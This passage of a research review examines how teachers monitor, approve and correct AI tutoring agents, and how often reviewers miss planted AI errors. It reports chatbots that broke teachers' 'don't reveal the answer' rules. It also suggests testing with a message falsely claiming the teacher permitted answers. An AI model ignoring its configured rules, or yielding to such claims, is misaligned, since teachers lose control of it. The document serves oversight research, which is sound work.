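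These limits are hard to design around because MRDash already displays the number of sessions per student and messages per session, and an incorrect hypothesis such as 3x + 2 = 21 is just what a mathematics teacher would want to see. As a compromise, one student suggested sharing the concept but not the details. The teacher would then learn that someone needs help with brackets without seeing every failed attempt.

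The researchers did not measure MRDash's effect on teaching. No instructor used it while running a course, and the accuracy of its summaries and risk signals has not yet been tested.

### Checking a claim against the student's words

*Design and Study of Evidence-Linked AI Support for Reviewing Multi-Source Student Synthesis* (Tahir, 2026), a University of Turku thesis, tested the kind of evidence link that MRDash's instructors lacked, though for student essays rather than tutoring chats. Its system helps teachers review short texts that students write after reading ten sources on biodiversity loss. GPT-5 judges which of 12 main ideas each text covers. The teacher can open a card for each idea to see the model's reason and a passage quoted from the student's text.

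Three people affiliated with the university tried it, only one of them a practising school teacher. Each reviewed two students' texts by hand, then the same two with the AI's judgements, and then a new one. All three, without being told to, checked AI claims against the student's text before accepting them. Tahir regards this "verification-first" habit as the main finding and argues that designers should build the whole tool around it.

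The usage logs make the habit look less dependable. The participant who opened the most evidence cards opened four in one case and five in another, out of a possible 12. Another opened none in the first case, and the school teacher opened none in the last. Participants could also check claims by reading the full text in another tab, so an unopened card does not prove blind trust. But they had already formed their own opinions of the first two texts, which made it natural to compare, and a teacher with thirty unread texts won't have that advantage.

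None of the participants found an invented quotation. During development, Tahir had the model check that its quotations appeared in the student's text, but it sometimes confirmed quotations that weren't there. Tahir replaced this check with ordinary code that searches the text for each quoted passage and lowers the score of any it cannot find.

This check catches invented evidence but not bad judgement. Participants found ideas marked as covered when the student had only touched on them. In the equation example, a summary might correctly quote 3x + 2 = 21 as evidence that the student does not understand brackets, when the student had miscopied the exercise. The quotation still gives the teacher a specific line to ask the student about, which a verdict alone would not.

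### Patterns across the class

A teacher can often act on a class-level pattern straight away. *ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tutor with a live dashboard, tried with 54 graduate students in one 75-minute session. Many students made errors with a concept called "scheme", which the instructor had not explained in the introduction. The dashboard brought the pattern to her attention, whereas individual session reports would have spread it across 54 summaries. She then explained the concept to everyone.

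*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lists the questions students most often ask an AI tutor. Twenty-one teachers in Washington State used the platform with more than 600 students and rated this feature as one of the most helpful for understanding what students needed. According to the report, it saved teachers hours of scanning. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the tool, and the evidence comes from teachers' own reports and platform logs, without classroom observation.

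All three of Tahir's participants were confused by the class percentages, partly because they could not tell how the system had calculated them. They found a written class report easier to interpret. But some teachers in *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025), a project on reading lessons, complained that the reports a language model wrote were too long. For the equation, "12 of 30 students left out the 2 when they expanded 3(x + 2)" is short and shows the teacher what to explain, which an orange box with "40%" in it doesn't.

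### Alerts during a lesson

ClassAid's dashboard gives the teacher three kinds of live alert.

- An agent alert appears when the tutor has been choosing its own style of help and gives direct technical help three times in a row.
- A process alert appears when a student clicks "dislike" on three of the tutor's messages within one task.
- An outcome alert appears when a student finishes a task in under three minutes.

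The session produced four agent alerts, three process alerts and eight outcome alerts, and the instructor and two teaching assistants dealt with 12 of the 15. The instructor also opened the logs of 46 students and changed the tutor's settings for 22 of them. At least 31 of those 46 had not triggered an alert. The instructor found them through other signs, such as repeated requests for answers, errors in their code or low scores. Five students received help in person.

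Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group and do not report how many alerts were justified. The process alert is especially weak because it depends on students recognising bad help and reporting it. Students rated only 53 of the tutor's 1,107 messages. A student whose tutor says to subtract 2 from both sides of 3x + 2 = 21 has no reason to click "dislike", since the advice looks like progress.

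#### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions need a teacher's attention. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 980 sessions, that adds 49 false alarms. The teacher then receives 67 alerts, of which 27% are correct.

| Sessions that need attention | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Missed |
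|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% | 0 |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 64% | 2 |
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 20 |

Perfect sensitivity barely improves the share of correct alerts, but a lower false-alarm rate more than doubles it. The original detector is still useful because reading the 67 flagged sessions at four minutes each takes about four and a half hours, compared with almost 67 hours for all 1,000. But a teacher who finds nothing wrong in nearly three out of four alerts may stop opening them.

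Given the last row of the table, a narrow rule is a better way to detect rare faults by the agent than a model's overall rating of a session. Students often ask for answers, so an alert for that will usually be right. A tutor will probably approve wrong equations much less often, so a detector with the same error rates would mostly raise false alarms. A narrow rule could alert the teacher only when the algebra checker rejects a line and the tutor tells the student to continue from it. This rule would miss many other faults, but the teacher could see at once why each alert appeared.

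### What controlled studies found about learning

In 2018, before tutors used large language models, an experiment showed for the first time that live analytics for teachers can improve learning. It tested Lumilo, smart glasses built by Ken Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University, which showed teachers symbols above the heads of students working with mathematics software. "Zzz" meant a student had done nothing for two minutes. Other symbols marked students who clicked through hints without thinking, used too few hints or kept getting answers wrong.

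Roughly 300 middle-school students in 18 classes took part in the study for a week, according to The Hechinger Report. Some teachers wore glasses with the analytics, some wore glasses that only let them view a student's screen from across the room, and some wore none. Students improved more on a mathematics test when their teachers wore the glasses with analytics than when their teachers wore none, and low-achieving students especially benefited.

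But more than half of that gain also appeared with the limited glasses. In a paper quoted by Tes (2018), the researchers suggest that students may have been more motivated because they knew a teacher was monitoring them. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that this effect would probably fade as the novelty wore off, and advised schools not to treat the study as a reason to monitor students more. The team had planned a large national study for spring 2020 but postponed it when schools closed.

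Without the third group, the researchers would have attributed the whole gain to the analytics. A trial of a dashboard for AI tutors needs a similar group, in which students see their teacher using a screen without the summaries and alerts. Lumilo also worked with mathematics software that had performed well in earlier studies. Lumilo's symbols directed teachers to students who needed help, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a dashboard helps teachers find a tutor's mistakes.

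None of the newer projects described here compared students' learning with and without the dashboard. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a paper on the future of AI in education, builds on Lumilo by proposing an assistant that teachers could question in ordinary language, for example about the help a particular student received on homework. The assistant would base its answers on the logs and mark which ones are uncertain. A prototype is in development, but the paper reports no results from it. Such an assistant could spare teachers from searching through menus, but they might miss the agent's mistakes if they don't think to ask about them.

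### Separating the student from the agent

Most of these dashboards describe the student. MRDash classifies the student's prompts, Lumilo flagged idle or struggling students, and the Turku system covers the student's reading and writing.

A view that shows only students' behaviour can lead a teacher to the wrong conclusion. Suppose 12 students forget to distribute a factor of 3, the agent gives nine of them a hint about subtraction, and all nine then get the wrong answer. The view would show a group that keeps failing despite receiving help. The teacher might decide that these students need extra practice, when the hint should be fixed first.

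ClassAid comes closest to showing both the student's side and the tutor's. Its page for each student includes the conversation, the system's analysis of the student's question and code, and the style of help the tutor used. Two instructors reviewed 106 cases in which the tutor had chosen the style itself. One judged the choice mostly correct in 88% of cases and the other in 82%. Even in this fairly reliable system, each instructor found at least one choice in ten questionable, so teachers have reason to review the tutor's choices as well as the students.

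However, the information was hard to put together. One of eight educators interviewed about ClassAid said details of students' behaviour were scattered across several views. Another pointed out that the dashboard identifies students who often ask for direct answers, but the teacher has to search for the questions those students asked.

### A screen for the equation lesson

The evidence supports a view that starts with a few short statements and lets the teacher open the material behind each one. For the lesson on 3(x + 2) = 21, the view might have three levels and show the student's work and the agent's decisions side by side.

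| Time available | Student's work | Agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 12 of 30 students left out the 2 | 9 of the 12 received a hint about subtraction |
| One minute | The 12 students, with the line each one wrote | The nine hints, each beside the line it answered |
| Five minutes | The conversation around one of those lines | The request's label, the algebra check and the chosen help for that turn |

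Ordinary code should do the counting and check that every quoted line appears in the conversation. A language model can group similar mistakes and write the short statements. Teachers must be able to open the lines behind each group, because the model may, for example, have put a miscopied exercise with bracket errors.

The full conversation belongs at the last level, where the teacher opens it for a particular reason. This gives instructors the evidence they asked for, avoids the constant live viewing that some educators rejected, and leaves the room for half-formed ideas that some students wanted. It is a compromise, since even one line can reveal a wrong idea that a student would rather keep private.

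The system should also prepare its summaries before the teacher opens the page. In Tahir's sessions, requests to the language model took 26.5 seconds on average, and five of the 74 took more than a minute. Tahir reduced the wait by evaluating each text when the student submitted it and storing the result. A live lesson changes too quickly for that to work everywhere, so the page can update the counts continuously and show when the written summary was last updated.

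Blank fields are as risky on the screen as in the log. In one of Tahir's cases, the AI's judgement on one of the main ideas was missing, and a teacher in a hurry will probably assume that such a gap means nothing is wrong.

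## Approving, interrupting and changing the agent

A teacher who learns that nine students received the wrong hint also needs a way to act on it. Teachers can act at four points. Before the lesson, they can set the agent's goals, materials and rules. Before a message goes out, they can approve, edit or replace it. During the session, they can pause the agent or take over from it. Afterwards, they can correct the record or ask the developer to change the part that failed.

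### Six levels of control

In a chapter for the OECD (2021), the education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted the car industry's six levels of driving automation to classrooms. The technology takes over more of the organising at each level, and from level 4 the teacher no longer has to watch it. The last column below applies the levels to a tutoring agent.

| Level | Who is in control | What the teacher watches | Example |
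|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | Teacher | The class | No agent |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Teacher, with information from the technology | Everything | The agent drafts messages and the teacher sends them |
| 2. Partial automation | Teacher, except for specific tasks | Everything | The agent sends hints while the teacher follows a dashboard |
| 3. Conditional automation | Technology, for a wider set of tasks | The technology's work and its calls for help | The agent chooses exercises and gives all feedback, but alerts the teacher when a student is stuck |
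| 4. High automation | Technology, within one subject | Nothing, except in special cases | The agent helps with algebra homework in the evening |
| 5. Full automation | Technology, in every subject | Nothing | The agent replaces the teacher |

Molenaar notes that full automation may never be appropriate in education. The levels describe how an agent is used, so the same agent can work at level 1 when a class starts a new topic, at level 2 a week later and at level 4 at nine in the evening.

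Level 3 depends on the technology detecting when it needs help. Software can easily detect that a student has stopped making progress, but an agent that has mistakenly accepted 3x + 2 = 21 as correct has no basis for alerting the teacher. At this level, alerts about such mistakes therefore have to come from something other than the agent's judgement, such as a separate algebra checker.

*Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a different ordering, with five levels of teacher-AI teaming based on whether working together is likely to build or hold back the teacher's professional competence. Molenaar's levels are more useful here because they show who has to notice a fault.

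### Setting goals and rules before use

At level 4, a teacher can influence the agent only beforehand and afterwards, so it matters whether the agent follows the teacher's settings. *Will It Teach as Intended?* tested this with 27 middle-school teachers at workshops in two US states in summer 2026. After a 20-minute introduction, the teachers had about an hour to configure and test a chatbot. They described its purpose and rules in their own words, gave it a persona and could choose from six language models.

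The researchers linked each reply to the message before it and to the teacher's settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 1 to 4 on four criteria, with a 3 or 4 counting as a pass. Of the 27 chatbots, 24 (88.9%) passed for answering the message, 22 (81.5%) for matching the persona, 19 (70.4%) for following the rules and 16 (59.3%) for serving the stated purpose.

The result for purpose may be too harsh. A teacher's purpose often covers a whole conversation, such as planning a science project, but a reply earned full marks only if it served the entire purpose. A good hint about one bracket would score badly against "teach students to solve linear equations". The result for rules is harder to dismiss. One teacher gave two models the same instruction not to reveal the answer, and one of them revealed it anyway. The scores agreed well with human ratings, but the researchers measured this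 agreement on the same 58 exchanges they had used to refine the scoring instructions. The teachers also wrote all the test messages.

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that real users of chatbots behave differently from the educators who test them. The study followed 214 chatbots that 87 university educators built during an online course. Thirty-six of the chatbots reached their intended users, who held 902 conversations with them. The educators had tried 91% of the ordinary ways in which people used these chatbots. But they had tested only six of the 23 ways in which users tried to misuse them, counted separately for each chatbot, such as seeking answers or asking for ghostwritten work.

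Many of these educators had written a suitable rule without checking that it worked. Chatbots instructed not to give direct answers accounted for 92% of the failures in which a chatbot gave the student the answer. Chatbots whose educators tested more did not fail less, although 36 chatbots are too few to rule out a benefit. Xiao and colleagues think that educators, when testing, naturally play the cooperative student they have in mind, and recommend at least one test conversation for each known kind of misuse.

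For the equation 3x + 2 = 21, a teacher could write the rule "Give at most two hints about the same mistake, then explain the rule with a different equation." The teacher could then enter the equation and ask for x, ask again more insistently, and claim that the teacher has allowed the agent to give the answer. The third message is the most useful test because a cooperative student would never send it. If the school might switch models, the teacher should repeat the test on each one.

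Some teachers would prefer simpler controls to written rules. In *Exploring Teacher-Chatbot Interaction and Affect in Block-Based Programming* (2026), seven groups of teachers asked to be able to turn off particular AI features for students, and teachers also wanted to set how much detail the chatbot gives. *PIVOT* (2026) offers controls for particular kinds of help, such as giving a hint or focusing the student's attention. These controls use steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activations to push its replies in a chosen direction. Of 30 teachers, 22 preferred a conversation produced with the controls, three preferred one produced from the same prompt without them, and five had no preference. Such controls could replace a paragraph of instructions, but developers can add them only to models whose activations they can access.

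There is good evidence that agents designed by teachers can help students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 55 classes with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use them straight away and which would wait at least a term. Scores on supervised exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the class-level analysis (0.02 to 0.51).

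The comparison classes had no such tools, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the instructors' control from that of the tools themselves. Instructors also had regular technical support, which most schoolteachers lack. Even with that support, one instructor changed a prompt several times and the tool still answered the discussion questions. Another never released an agent because its answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. Li and colleagues reasonably left that class out of their main analysis of the tools' effect, but the instructor's decision is a good example of oversight before use.

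### Approving every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes the most detailed test of approving messages one by one. It took place on Eedi, a mathematics platform that UK schools use in lessons. The trial used LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (now an old model) with extra training for teaching.

The seven-week trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and 74 to live tutoring by chat. Each time a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or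 replaced it before the student saw it.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes messages with edits of one or two characters, which usually removed or changed an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters.

Of the 926 edits and rewrites, 44.3% were mainly about pacing, 33.6% about factual or contextual clarity and 19.5% about tone. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. It also had no record of earlier sessions, so tutors added greetings for students they had helped before. An algebra checker could not have made most of these changes, because it cannot detect when a student is getting frustrated.

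#### What students learned

The researchers compared the three kinds of help on three outcomes. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | LearnLM minus human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | +1.8 points (−1.7 to +5.4) |
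| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | +0.4 points (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) | +5.5 points (−1.4 to +12.4) |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than pre-written hints at helping students correct mistakes. The comparison between LearnLM and human tutors is less certain. The paper's abstract reports the 5.5-point advantage on the next unit without its interval, which includes zero. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better on this outcome. That is encouraging, but the outcome covers only students who started the next unit on the same day, so it is weak evidence of lasting learning. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used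 these when working alone, the measured difference would be smaller than the true one.

#### What the trial shows about oversight

No students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial cannot show how much the tutors' edits contributed. The students might have learned just as much from the unedited drafts, or many might have given up in frustration.

The error count may also miss errors in the drafts that tutors approved. The researchers report no harmful content and five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. The main text describes an audit of all the drafts, but also says that tutors searched for these problems in "the corpus of edits and re-writes". The appendix on edits confirms that this coding covered the modified drafts, and neither passage describes anyone rechecking the 2,691 approved ones.

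All five errors were therefore in drafts that a tutor had changed. They make up 0.5% of those 926 drafts, and the number of errors in approved drafts is unknown. If 1% of the approved drafts had contained a mistake, 27 mistakes would have reached students and the reported count would still be five. The true number may well be low, because LearnLM had the question, the correct answer and an explanation of the student's misconception, and the tutors were experienced. Someone would have to recheck a random sample of the approved messages to find out.

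The five errors also show that an approval screen needs to include the student's answer alongside the draft. One draft said the student had chosen "Certain", which the tutor corrected to "Impossible". A tutor who saw only the draft could not have caught this. In the equation example, "Good start. Now subtract 2 from both sides" seems sensible until the teacher sees 3x + 2 = 21 next to the original exercise. The teacher can then replace the draft with a question about the bracket or, if the student has already had four such hints, an explanation of the rule.

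#### What approval costs

After the trial, the researchers ran an informal workload test in which six tutors played students and six acted as tutors. The "students" started a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute.

| Measure | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Minutes per chat | 3.9 | 5.1 |
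| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervising tutors handled 52% more chats at once than tutors working alone, but each chat took longer, so they completed only 16% more per hour. These figures optimistically assume that a tutor can work at breaking point for a full hour. A typical chat had about eight turns, so a tutor at this pace would have roughly 11 seconds for each draft. If 30 students needed help at once, a school would need 9 supervising tutors instead of 14 working alone.

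Almost all of the £0.861 pays for the human tutor, since the model costs £0.0037 per chat. A school could therefore cut the cost by more than 99% by dropping approval, and will be under pressure to do so once the drafts look reliable.

Checking everything can also be unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using the AI's known weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, and about making sure borderline cases were fair.

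### Assembling feedback from several drafts

Approval is more practical when the student doesn't need a reply within seconds. *AICoFe* (Becerra, Palma and Cobos, 2026) describes a system for feedback on university students' presentations. Teachers and classmates score a presentation and write comments. Three language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1) each draft feedback from these scores and comments, covering strengths, areas for improvement and an action plan. The teacher picks sentences or paragraphs from the drafts, edits them and sends the result.

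Choosing sentences from three models' drafts requires more of a decision than pressing "approve", and comparing the drafts makes it easier to notice a claim that appears in only one. But the teacher has three times as much to read, and sentences from different models may not fit together. The drafts can also share a mistake, since all three models work from the same comments.

AICoFe also records how much of each message came from each model and how much the teacher changed. A teacher could notice from this record, for example, that they have barely edited anything for a month, which would be a good reason to read the next few drafts more closely.

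Becerra and colleagues also trained the three models on 50 earlier pieces of feedback that teachers had reviewed and refined. Teachers' corrections can therefore improve later drafts, but any mistakes the teachers missed also enter the training data. About 80 students and five teachers at the Autonomous University of Madrid are using the system. Becerra and colleagues report that students find the feedback coherent and useful, but they have not yet compared it with feedback written in the usual way.

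### Stepping in during a session

If the agent replies without waiting for approval, the teacher can still pause it or take over. Stopping it for the whole class can interrupt more than necessary, so the teacher also needs narrower options. In the equation lesson, the teacher might pause the agent for one student, or pause only its hints on exercises with brackets. Pausing only those hints is easy in a modular tutor because the software can turn off the hint module for those exercises and leave the rest running.

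The LearnLM trial gives a rough idea of how pausing the agent would affect students if pre-written hints replaced it. About 65% of students who received a pre-written hint corrected their mistake on the next try, compared with about 93% of those who chatted with a supervised agent. Eedi's hints are unusually specific, with one for each wrong answer, so a general message such as "check your work" would probably do worse.

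Students can also call in the teacher themselves. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a programming tool in which students request an AI hint and can pass the problem to a human instructor if the hint doesn't help, so the instructor doesn't have to read the hints that worked. But *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) reports that in a later deployment, the instructors' feedback was incorrect or insufficient about half the time, even when they knew the subject well. These questions were probably harder than average because an AI hint had already failed, but the result shows that passing a problem to a human doesn't guarantee a correction. Like ClassAid's "dislike" alerts, the tool also depends on students recognising bad help.

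#### How long a teacher's help lasts

When a teacher steps in, the benefit may be brief. Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, studied 339 students in 14 US classes that used MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program. Teachers pressed a button to record when they had helped a student. Within a session, students who received help tended to learn more new skills, though the correlation was weak (about 0.13). Help in one session did not predict how many new skills a student learned in the next.

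The teachers also tended to return to the same students. Students who had received help before received it in 6.8% of sessions, compared with 2.6% for those who had not. Students who were idle in one session were slightly less likely to receive help in the next. The nine teachers whom the researchers interviewed separately had stressed spreading their attention fairly, although returning to a student who needs more help can also be fair.

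Teachers' help may still be useful despite these results. Teachers choose to help students who are struggling, the next session often covers different skills, and the records don't distinguish a full explanation from a quick answer. Teachers recorded help in only about 4% of student sessions, so they may not have recorded all of it. Jin and colleagues suggest dashboards that show which students have had few visits from the teacher.

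The study is about helping students, not correcting an agent, but it suggests a limit to what a teacher can achieve by walking around the room. The teacher can explain to one student why the 3 multiplies both terms, and that student may finish the exercise, but the unchanged agent can still give the next student the same wrong hint.

### Correcting the record and changing the agent

A wrong record can affect a student long after the conversation ends. Suppose a student who knows how to expand a bracket copies 3(x + 2) = 21 incorrectly, and the system lowers its estimate of that skill from 0.40 to 0.215. A teacher who talks to the student can mark the line as a copying mistake, and the software can restore the estimate to 0.40. With the slip, guess and learning values used earlier, the student then needs two correct answers instead of three to pass the 0.95 threshold for moving on (the estimate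 rises to 0.79, then 0.952).

When a teacher corrects one of the agent's estimates, the log should keep the original and add the correction as a new entry with the teacher's name and reason. Otherwise, a developer could not later work out why the agent gave an easy exercise on Tuesday and a hard one on Wednesday. The software also has to recalculate every later estimate, because correcting only the first would leave the rest wrong.

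If the agent keeps making the same mistake, someone has to change the agent itself. For example, a teacher can report the nine hints about subtraction, and a developer can revise the hint module's instructions. The developer should then rerun the nine conversations and some that went well, since the revision can cause faults elsewhere.

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping a before-and-after pair for each repair, with the test message, the failed reply, the edit to the prompt and the new reply to the same message. Playlab, the platform in their study, keeps no accessible history of prompt changes, so educators would have to save these pairs by hand. A school choosing a platform should ask for this history so that teachers can undo a change that made things worse.

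### Comparing delay, workload and harm

| When the teacher acts | Delay for the student | Teacher's work | Harm it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | None | Writing and testing rules | Foreseeable faults, for every student | The model ignores a rule, or nobody tested the case |
| Before a message is sent | Until the teacher has read the draft | Every message | A bad message, before the student sees it | The teacher approves a mistake |
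| During the session | None until the teacher steps in | Watching for alerts and helping individuals | Further bad messages in the same lesson | The first few students receive bad advice |
| Afterwards | None | Checking records and reporting faults | The same fault in later lessons | Nobody recalls the advice already sent |

Suppose 12 students leave out the 2, one per minute, and the agent gives each of them the hint about subtraction. A teacher who approves messages can spare all 12, but must also read the agent's messages to everyone else. If an alert appears after the third bad hint and the teacher takes two minutes to pause the module, five students receive the hint and seven do not. A repair that evening helps none of the 12, but it protects every later class without further work from the teacher.

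For ordinary hints, it makes sense to rely mainly on tested rules, narrow alerts and later repairs, because a teacher can usually undo the damage from one bad hint. Approval is better suited to feedback that can wait or that affects a grade. A teacher could also use approval as a trial period, approving the first 20 drafts on a new topic before letting the agent reply on its own. At 11 seconds per draft, this would take about four minutes. The trial would catch a fault that appears in most drafts, but a fault in one draft out of ten would have a 12% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

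## Testing whether oversight catches mistakes

Having a teacher approve the first 20 drafts protects students only if the teacher recognises the bad ones. A school cannot tell whether this happens from its ordinary records, because they include the changes reviewers made but not the mistakes they missed.

The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that teaching assistants agreed with 88% of an AI tool's judgements about student essays and corrected the other 12%. These figures don't show what share of the tool's mistakes the assistants caught, although the article presents the corrections as evidence of how important human oversight is. The figures would be the same if the tool had been wrong 12% of the time and the assistants had caught every mistake, or if it had been wrong 30% of the time and they had missed more than half.

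An absence of complaints is just as hard to interpret. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), no teacher identified a mathematical error in the final version of an AI-written problem, and the paper concludes that such errors are rare. However, 18 student comments described the mathematics as unclear. An unclear problem isn't necessarily wrong, so these comments don't establish that teachers missed errors. Measuring how many errors teachers miss requires knowing beforehand where the errors are.

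### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) distinguishes two resulting mistakes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem that the system failed to point out, as when a teacher sees no alert and assumes the hints are fine. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output, as when a teacher approves a hint to subtract 2 from only the left side of 3x + 2 = 21.

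The Safety Report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. An approval screen can have the same effect, because a teacher can approve a hint with one click but has to write a new one to replace it.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

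*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to check carefully. Teachers have a reason to check, but they are short of time.

### What tutors and teachers missed

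Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 misjudged four of the 20 examples in each set. Participants worked without AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, or with its verdict and some form of explanation.

| What the tutor saw | Tutor wrong where the AI was wrong | Tutor wrong where the AI was right | Seconds per example |
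|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 6.7 |
| Verdict | 66% | 21% | 5.9 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 20% | 11.1 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 10.3 |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 72% | 16% | 11.9 |

Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect on reliance. Neither form of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both made people take longer. The four examples were hard, since tutors without AI did about as well as chance.

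The tutors also overruled correct verdicts. With written reasons, they corrected an average of one of the AI's four mistakes in each set of 20, but changed about two and a half of its 16 correct verdicts to wrong ones. They were therefore right about 14.5 times out of 20, compared with 16 for the AI alone. A test of oversight therefore has to count the correct replies that reviewers make worse.

Chen and colleagues made the AI correct on the first five examples in each condition so that participants would not lose confidence in it. That may have increased their trust, but an agent that performs well in its first week could also increase a teacher's trust.

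In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. The news site Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part, and describes work worth eight points that was scored five, with the screen showing everything teachers needed to notice the mistake. The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from a fair one. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers were told an AI had given the score, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. When the score was too generous, it made no difference whether teachers were told it came from a person or an AI.

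The 22% figure is a comparison of two average gaps, so it does not measure how many teachers missed the mistake. The result still matters for tutoring because an agent can be too harsh in a similar way, such as by rejecting the correct line x + 2 = 7.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured how often raters caught an AI judge's mistakes. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted mistakes.

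The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores kept for analysis and with 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can detect unreliable output. The raters did trust the planted scores less on average, but they let more than half of them pass, even though they had already formed their own opinion of every video.

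Raters changed their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that people often recognise a problem without acting on it, but a rater whose own score was already right had no reason to change it. In a live tutoring system, though, doing nothing would leave a bad hint in place.

In both studies that report a detection rate, mistakes were far more frequent than they should be with a good agent. A teacher who sees one bad hint in a hundred will probably catch a smaller share of the bad hints than these studies found, because a long run of good hints gives little reason to keep checking.

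### A test with planted faults

A school or developer can measure detection by planting faults in the agent's work and letting teachers review it as usual.

1. Collect about 400 turns and ask two teachers who won't take part in the test to confirm that they are sound.
2. Put a fault into 40 of them. A language model can write the faulty versions. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that rewrote replies so that they stayed fluent and kept their style but became wrong. A person should check each one, since some may turn out correct or absurd.
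3. Tell teachers that a test will take place during the term, but not when. Give them their normal screen, workload and time.
4. Protect real students. If a teacher approves a planted draft, the software should send the original sound version instead. To test live replies, colleagues can play some of the students.
5. Record what the teacher flags, when they flag it, what they change and when the correction arrives.

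The faults should be of several kinds, because each requires the teacher to look at something different.

| Fault | Example | What the teacher needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics | The agent accepts 3x + 2 = 21 | The original exercise |
| Correct work rejected | The agent marks x + 2 = 7 as wrong | The student's method |
| Student misquoted | The agent says the student wrote 3x − 2 = 21 | The student's message |
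| Unsuitable help | The agent answers a bracket error with a hint about subtraction | The student's first mistake |
| Broken course rule | The agent gives away x = 5 | The course settings |

The developer can test whether explanations help by showing them on a random half of the turns. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, uses a similar design. Teachers grade short examples with no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade and a rationale. Some of the AI grades are deliberately inaccurate.

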